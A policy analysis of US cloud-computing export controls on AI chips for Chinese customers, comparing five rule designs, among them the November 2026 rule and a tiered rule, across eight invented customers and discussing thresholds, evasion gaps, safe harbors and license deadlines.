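Other customers may buy the chips that restricted customers would have used. Nvidia said in November 2025 that its chips for cloud companies were sold out. In January 2026 BIS was worried enough about supply to require that chip exports to China not divert factory capacity from American customers, according to the Federal Register. When the government began requiring licenses for Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, the company took a $4.5 billion charge and estimated that it would lose about $8 billion of sales in the following quarter, but its total revenue that quarter still rose from $44.1 billion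 to $46.7 billion. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China and had few other buyers for it, so lost sales of the B200, which it can sell to almost anyone, should be easier to replace.

The scarcity argument therefore holds up well for Nvidia, at least while demand for chips exceeds supply. If AI spending falls, losing Chinese demand will hurt the company much more. The argument doesn't apply to Johor even now, because its data centers can't be moved to Texas along with the chips.

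The claim that restrictions would leave officials knowing less about Chinese companies' computing is the least convincing part of the objection. Before the rule, American officials knew little about what Chinese companies ran in Malaysia, and the Malaysian ministry had no details of operators' Chinese customers. Confidentiality agreements bound most operators, and those that only provided space and power often didn't know who was using the computers. With the new reports to BIS and Malaysia's disclosure law, both governments should know more than they did in October. That would change if the customers moved to Huawei chips inside China, where BIS would receive no reports and could not threaten to cut anyone off.

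Any loss of US influence would come more slowly. A Malaysian company that waits months for a license while Amazon doesn't have to wait may decide that its next data center shouldn't depend on US approval. In 2026 it can't get chips in quantity anywhere else, but by the time Huawei can supply them, how quickly BIS handled the company's applications may affect which supplier it chooses.

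## Comparing rule designs on the same eight customers

A restriction's benefits and drawbacks depend on which customers it stops. The eight customers in this table are invented. Each rents from a different data center in Norway and uses less than half of that site's computing power.

| Customer | What it rents | Aggregate TPP | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen game studio | 5 petabytes of storage, and game servers on ordinary processors | 0 | Allow |
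| Chinese cloud-gaming company | 2,000 RTX 4090 graphics cards | 10.6 million | Allow |
| Chinese video app | 1,000 H100s for recommendations | 15.8 million | Allow |
| Chinese carmaker's European unit | 500 B200s to train driving software | 18 million | Allow |
| Chinese university group | 64 H100s to study ocean currents | 1 million | Allow |
| Chinese model developer | 10,000 B200s to train language models | 360 million | Stop |
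| Singapore start-up | 1,000 H100s to train speech-recognition software | 15.8 million | Allow |
| Military-linked Chinese institute | 100 H100s to adapt an open language model | 1.6 million | Stop |

Chinese funds own 30 percent of the start-up but have no say over its board, and it has no Chinese clients. The institute is on the Entity List and wants a model that can sort intercepted messages.

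The last column is a judgment based on two aims, keeping AI capability from restricted companies and armed forces and leaving ordinary commerce alone. Two entries are debatable. The carmaker's cluster, running at 40 percent of its peak speed, could train a language model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3 in about 12 weeks, so allowing it means trusting the carmaker to use it only for work on cars. Someone concerned only about military use might also let the developer rent, since the evidence that commercial models help the Chinese armed forces is mostly indirect.

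### Five designs and their results

1. **A ban on all cloud service.** Providers may not sell restricted-country companies anything, including storage.
2. **A ban on listed parties only.** Providers refuse anyone on a US government list and serve everyone else.
3. **The November 2026 rule**, with each company's chips counted separately.
4. **A purpose test alone.** Providers refuse weapons, military and intelligence work, but believe what customers tell them unless they have evidence against it.
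5. **A tiered rule.** Customers can rent up to 75 H100s, or the equivalent in TPP, without any checks. Above that, providers check identity and ownership, and refuse military customers. A restricted-country company needs a license for more than 2,000 H100s (31.7 million TPP), the size above which ChinaTalk counts a cluster as useful for frontier training.

The tiered rule draws on Tan's suggestion that BIS could examine license applications only for clusters big enough to train frontier models. Mistakes are in bold.

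| Customer | All cloud service | Listed parties | November rule | Purpose test | Tiered rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game studio | **Refuse** | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Cloud-gaming company | **Refuse** | Allow | Allow | Allow | Check, then allow |
| Video app | **Refuse** | Allow | Allow, with a report | Allow | Check, then allow |
| Carmaker's unit | **Refuse** | Allow | **License** | Allow | Check, then allow |
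| University group | **Refuse** | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Model developer | Refuse | **Allow** | License | **Allow** | License |
| Singapore start-up | Allow | Allow | Check, then allow | Allow | Check, then allow |
| Military-linked institute | Refuse | Refuse | **Allow** | **Allow** | Check, then refuse |

Counting mistakes is a poor way to rank the designs, because the developer accounts for more than 99 percent of the computing power that ought to be stopped. The ban on listed parties makes only one mistake but lets nearly all of that computing power through, while the November rule makes two mistakes and stops nearly all of it.

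### Harmless customers that a rule stops

The ban on all cloud service makes five of the six wrong refusals. Refusing the game studio is the least defensible, because nobody can train a useful model on its disks and ordinary processors, and it could move its files to Alibaba. The university group has AI chips, but it would need about four years to train a model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3 with them. The ban's only advantage over the other designs is that it also denies the institute storage and email.

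The November rule's mistake with the carmaker is less serious, because BIS might grant a license. But if the Norwegian operator was already serving the carmaker when the rule took effect, it must have the license by February 17, 2027. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that filing an application by then isn't enough. The carmaker could instead cut its cluster to 333 B200s to fit under the limit, but each training run would take 50% longer.

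Three other customers could easily end up needing a license under the November rule. If the cloud-gaming company, the university group and the institute all rented from the same data center, and BIS added restricted customers together, their chips would total

10.57 million + 1.01 million + 1.58 million = 13.16 million TPP

That is over the limit of 12 million. It is unclear whether BIS would add them together, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advise companies to find a way to measure aggregate TPP across all their customers. An operator that did so could get back under the limit by dropping either the gaming company or the institute. It would probably drop the institute, which pays for far less hardware, but it would have the same reason to drop a harmless customer with 100 H100s.

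The start-up isn't a restricted-country company, but it could need a license as soon as it signed a contract to provide its speech model to a company in Shanghai. BIS would then treat the Norwegian operator as providing computing power "for" the Shanghai company.

### Dangerous customers that a rule allows

A list doesn't stop the model developer, which isn't on it. With 10,000 B200s, the developer could complete a training run on the scale of DeepSeek-V3 in about four days, or one on the scale of Grok 4 in about 21 months. The government could add it to the list, but companies can restructure. After the United States blacklisted Huawei, Huawei sold its phone brand Honor to a consortium that included the Chinese government (Liu, 2025, *Beijing's anger at 'extremely malicious' US move to ramp up pressure*). Honor has never been on the list. BIS's suspended rule on companies at least 50 percent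 owned by listed parties could affect tens of thousands of companies, but it wouldn't cover a business that a listed company had fully sold. While that rule is suspended, the institute could also rent through a subsidiary.

*Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) recommends a list-based approach even for large clusters. It advises BIS to check the identity of customers whose training runs exceed 10²⁶ operations, and to bar only listed ones. That would stop none of the eight customers, because the developer that would pass the threshold after about four months isn't listed, and the listed institute would need about 80 years to reach it. Heim and Egan reasoned that existing models hadn't proved dangerous enough to justify strong restrictions, and that the government could quickly cut off access if later ones did. The first reason is much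 weaker in 2026, when AI models can find serious flaws in widely used software.

The November rule allows the institute's rental because its 100 H100s are only 13 percent of the limit. At 40 percent of peak speed, those chips could train an open model with 30 billion weights on another 10 billion tokens in about 13 hours. The older controls on military intelligence may still apply if the operator knows what the institute is doing. BIS can also require a license by notifying a company directly, but National Law Review describes this power as covering chips at risk of going to "the restricted data center end use". That use begins above 12 million TPP, so BIS probably could not use the power to stop a rental of 100 chips.

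The purpose test allows the institute if it lies about its work. It also allows the developer, even if the developer tells the truth, because training a general-purpose language model isn't weapons work. Adding such training to the forbidden purposes would stop an honest developer, but a dishonest one could say it was training a recommendation system.

Officials can also apply a narrow purpose test broadly. According to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the Secretary of Commerce relied on the military-intelligence controls to tell Anthropic, by letter, that it needed a license to export two of its models to foreign nationals anywhere in the world. In response, Anthropic shut down access to both models. If officials applied the same reasoning to rented chips, a purpose test could stop all eight customers.

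### Why the tiered rule does so well

Any tiered rule can do well on eight customers if its thresholds fall in the right gaps between them. The institute rents 100 H100s in this comparison, but it could avoid the check by renting 74.

The institute could also split its order. Heim and Egan suggest warnings when a customer reaches 50 and 80 percent of a threshold. Renting 50 chips from each of two providers would trigger the first warning at both, but splitting the same order evenly among three would trigger none. For customers close to the threshold, Heim and Egan propose that providers compare records using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that shows two companies which entries they have in common without revealing the rest. This would help detect the two-provider split, but it would help with the three-provider split only if providers also compared records of smaller customers.

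The license threshold is harder to set. A restricted company renting just under it could train a model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3 in about seven weeks. Lowering the threshold to 12 million TPP would prevent that, but the carmaker and the video app would then need licenses too. No threshold can separate the carmaker from a model developer that also rents 500 B200s. BIS has to accept that some smaller language models will be trained, make some carmakers wait for licenses, or find a way to check what the chips are used for.

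The tiered rule has two more dependable advantages. It doesn't need a definition of a recommender system, because the video app is below the license threshold whatever its software does. It also doesn't require anyone to ask who owns the game studio or the university group, whereas the November rule requires chip sellers to ask how a data center checks the ownership of all its customers.

### Safe harbors, deadlines and advisory opinions

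In *America needs an artificial intelligence coalition, not an AI fortress* (The Blaze, July 2026), Vidyanand Choudhary, a professor of information systems at the University of California, Irvine, proposed several ways to protect ordinary customers. The article was about the House remote access bill, but most of its proposals would also work with the November rule.

**Safe harbors** would protect companies that check their customers in good faith, even if a customer deceives them. They wouldn't change the results table, which shows what the law allows, but they could change what providers do. Some sellers of Nvidia's chips already refuse to supply any capacity for Chinese companies, so the university group may be unable to rent chips that the November rule allows it to use. An operator might also turn away the start-up because Chinese funds are among its shareholders. With a safe harbor,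 the operator could keep the shareholder register and a signed statement on file, and serve the start-up without fear of a penalty.

The drawback is that the institute might rent through a front company with convincing documents. A provider that had collected the right papers would then have little reason to investigate further. The protection should therefore end once the provider learns something that doesn't fit, such as a two-person trading firm paying for 100 H100s.

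**License deadlines** would mainly help the carmaker. BIS's regulations already call for a decision, or a referral to the President, within 90 days, but the clock stops in several situations, including while BIS waits for information from the applicant. A deadline also does little unless missing it has a consequence. If late applications were approved automatically, the developer could get its 10,000 B200s before BIS had finished reviewing its application. Limiting automatic approval to rentals below 2,000 H100s, which would include the carmaker's, would be safer. BIS already does something similar with its 25-day notification procedure for certain gaming cards.

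A more urgent change would be to let operators keep serving existing customers while BIS considers an application filed on time. The carmaker then wouldn't lose its cluster on February 17 because of a delay it couldn't control. But the developer could also keep training in the meantime, so BIS might reserve this change for smaller rentals as well.

**Advisory opinions and appeals** would help with different rows of the table. An operator could ask BIS whether the start-up's Chinese shareholders matter, or whether the cloud-gaming company's chips must be added to the university's. The answers could make the "allow" entries much more reliable. But IAPS cites only three BIS opinions on cloud services, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, and at that pace answers would come too late to be useful. Published answers to common questions would be more useful than private letters, because other operators could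 rely on them too. An appeal would help the carmaker only if BIS had refused it a license.

### Treating training and inference separately

Choudhary argues that "a massive training run is not the same as ordinary inference" and should face stricter controls. The distinction makes sense for a Chinese company that only runs a finished chatbot, but none of the eight customers does that. The carmaker trains models, so it would still need a license under the November rule. The video app both trains and runs its recommender, but it is already exempt. The institute could benefit from the distinction by adapting a model elsewhere and using the 100 H100s only to sort messages.

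The distinction is also hard to enforce by watching what customers do, but a provider could enforce it through the hardware. Heim and Egan note that inference, unlike training, needs fast links only within small groups of chips. BIS could therefore allow restricted companies more chips if the provider kept them in small, separate groups. A customer with 2,000 H100s in 250 unconnected servers could run a popular chatbot but would find it very difficult to train one large model. The provider would have to keep the servers apart, but it wouldn't have to inspect anyone's programs.

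This would let chatbot companies grow without giving them a training cluster. But small groups of chips are enough to adapt an existing model, and very large models may not fit on one server.

### Reviewing the thresholds

The cloud-gaming company shows why a review matters. Based on Nvidia's published speeds, the RTX 5090, the successor to the 4090, has a TPP of about 6,700. If the company replaced its 2,000 cards with 5090s, its total would rise from 10.6 million to 13.4 million TPP. It would then need a license, even if it still served the same games to the same players.

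Choudhary wants periodic reviews that could "update or retire controls as technology changes". A review could also lead BIS to tighten them. If better training methods persuaded BIS to lower the limit to 5 million TPP, the cloud-gaming company would need a license even with its old cards. At 1 million, the rule would cover the institute but also the university group. BIS could lower the limit for AI chips without affecting gaming by setting a separate, higher limit for graphics cards with slow links.

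### Which services a law should cover

Congress could protect the game studio more firmly by limiting what BIS may regulate. IAPS sets out three options for the items a remote access law could cover: AI chips and related computing hardware, anything on the Commerce Control List, or everything subject to the EAR. The House bill covers everything subject to the EAR. The Senate bill uses the Commerce Control List, as IAPS recommends, but that list includes many ordinary servers, often because of their encryption functions. Only the first and narrowest option would clearly put the game studio outside BIS's authority. Under the other two, the studio would depend on BIS continuing not to restrict remote access to ordinary servers.

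IAPS also recommends that the Senate bill cover platform as a service, in which the provider manages the machines and the customer supplies the data and programs. The bill covers infrastructure as a service but not platforms, so the model developer could train on a managed platform instead of renting bare servers. Including platforms would close that gap without affecting any of the harmless customers, provided the law covered only AI hardware.

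### The CSET and CNAS options

The two options that CSET published in 2023 with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, would sort the eight customers very differently. The first would control access by any user in China. With today's list of controlled chips, it would correctly stop the developer and the institute, but it would also stop the cloud-gaming company, the video app and the university group. It would allow the game studio, which uses no such chips, and the carmaker's unit, which is in Europe. But the developer could avoid the control too, by renting through a European subsidiary.

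The second option would ban American cloud services for China's military, security and intelligence services. It would block the institute, even if it wanted only storage, and allow the other seven customers, including the developer. CSET reported that Congress gave BIS the necessary authority over US persons in December 2022, but BIS had not used it by June 2023. CSET also warned that it is nearly impossible to be confident that any Chinese organization is purely commercial.

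Both options apply only to US persons, which leaves a large gap for customers in Norway. CSET gave the example of a French company's data center in Indonesia, which the United States could not control in this way unless Americans were involved in the sale. Similarly, a Norwegian operator with no American staff could serve all eight customers. CSET thought foreign providers might keep Americans out of their China sales teams.

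CSET advised against the first option. Its *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule* also recommended against controlling American companies' rentals to Chinese customers, partly because few Chinese organizations were likely to want them while the gap between Chinese and foreign computing power remained small. That was a reasonable guess at the time, but by 2026 Chinese companies were renting the equivalent of about a million H100s worldwide.

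The second option is still useful because it addresses the one case that the November rule wrongly permits. BIS could adapt it by requiring a license for any amount of computing power from controlled chips when the operator knows the customer is on a US list for military reasons or works for the armed forces. Because this requirement would attach to the chips, it would also apply to a Norwegian operator without American staff. The operator would have to compare the names of everyone renting controlled chips with US lists, which is cheap to automate. The university group could keep its 64 H100s, while the institute would have to find a front company or do without the chips.
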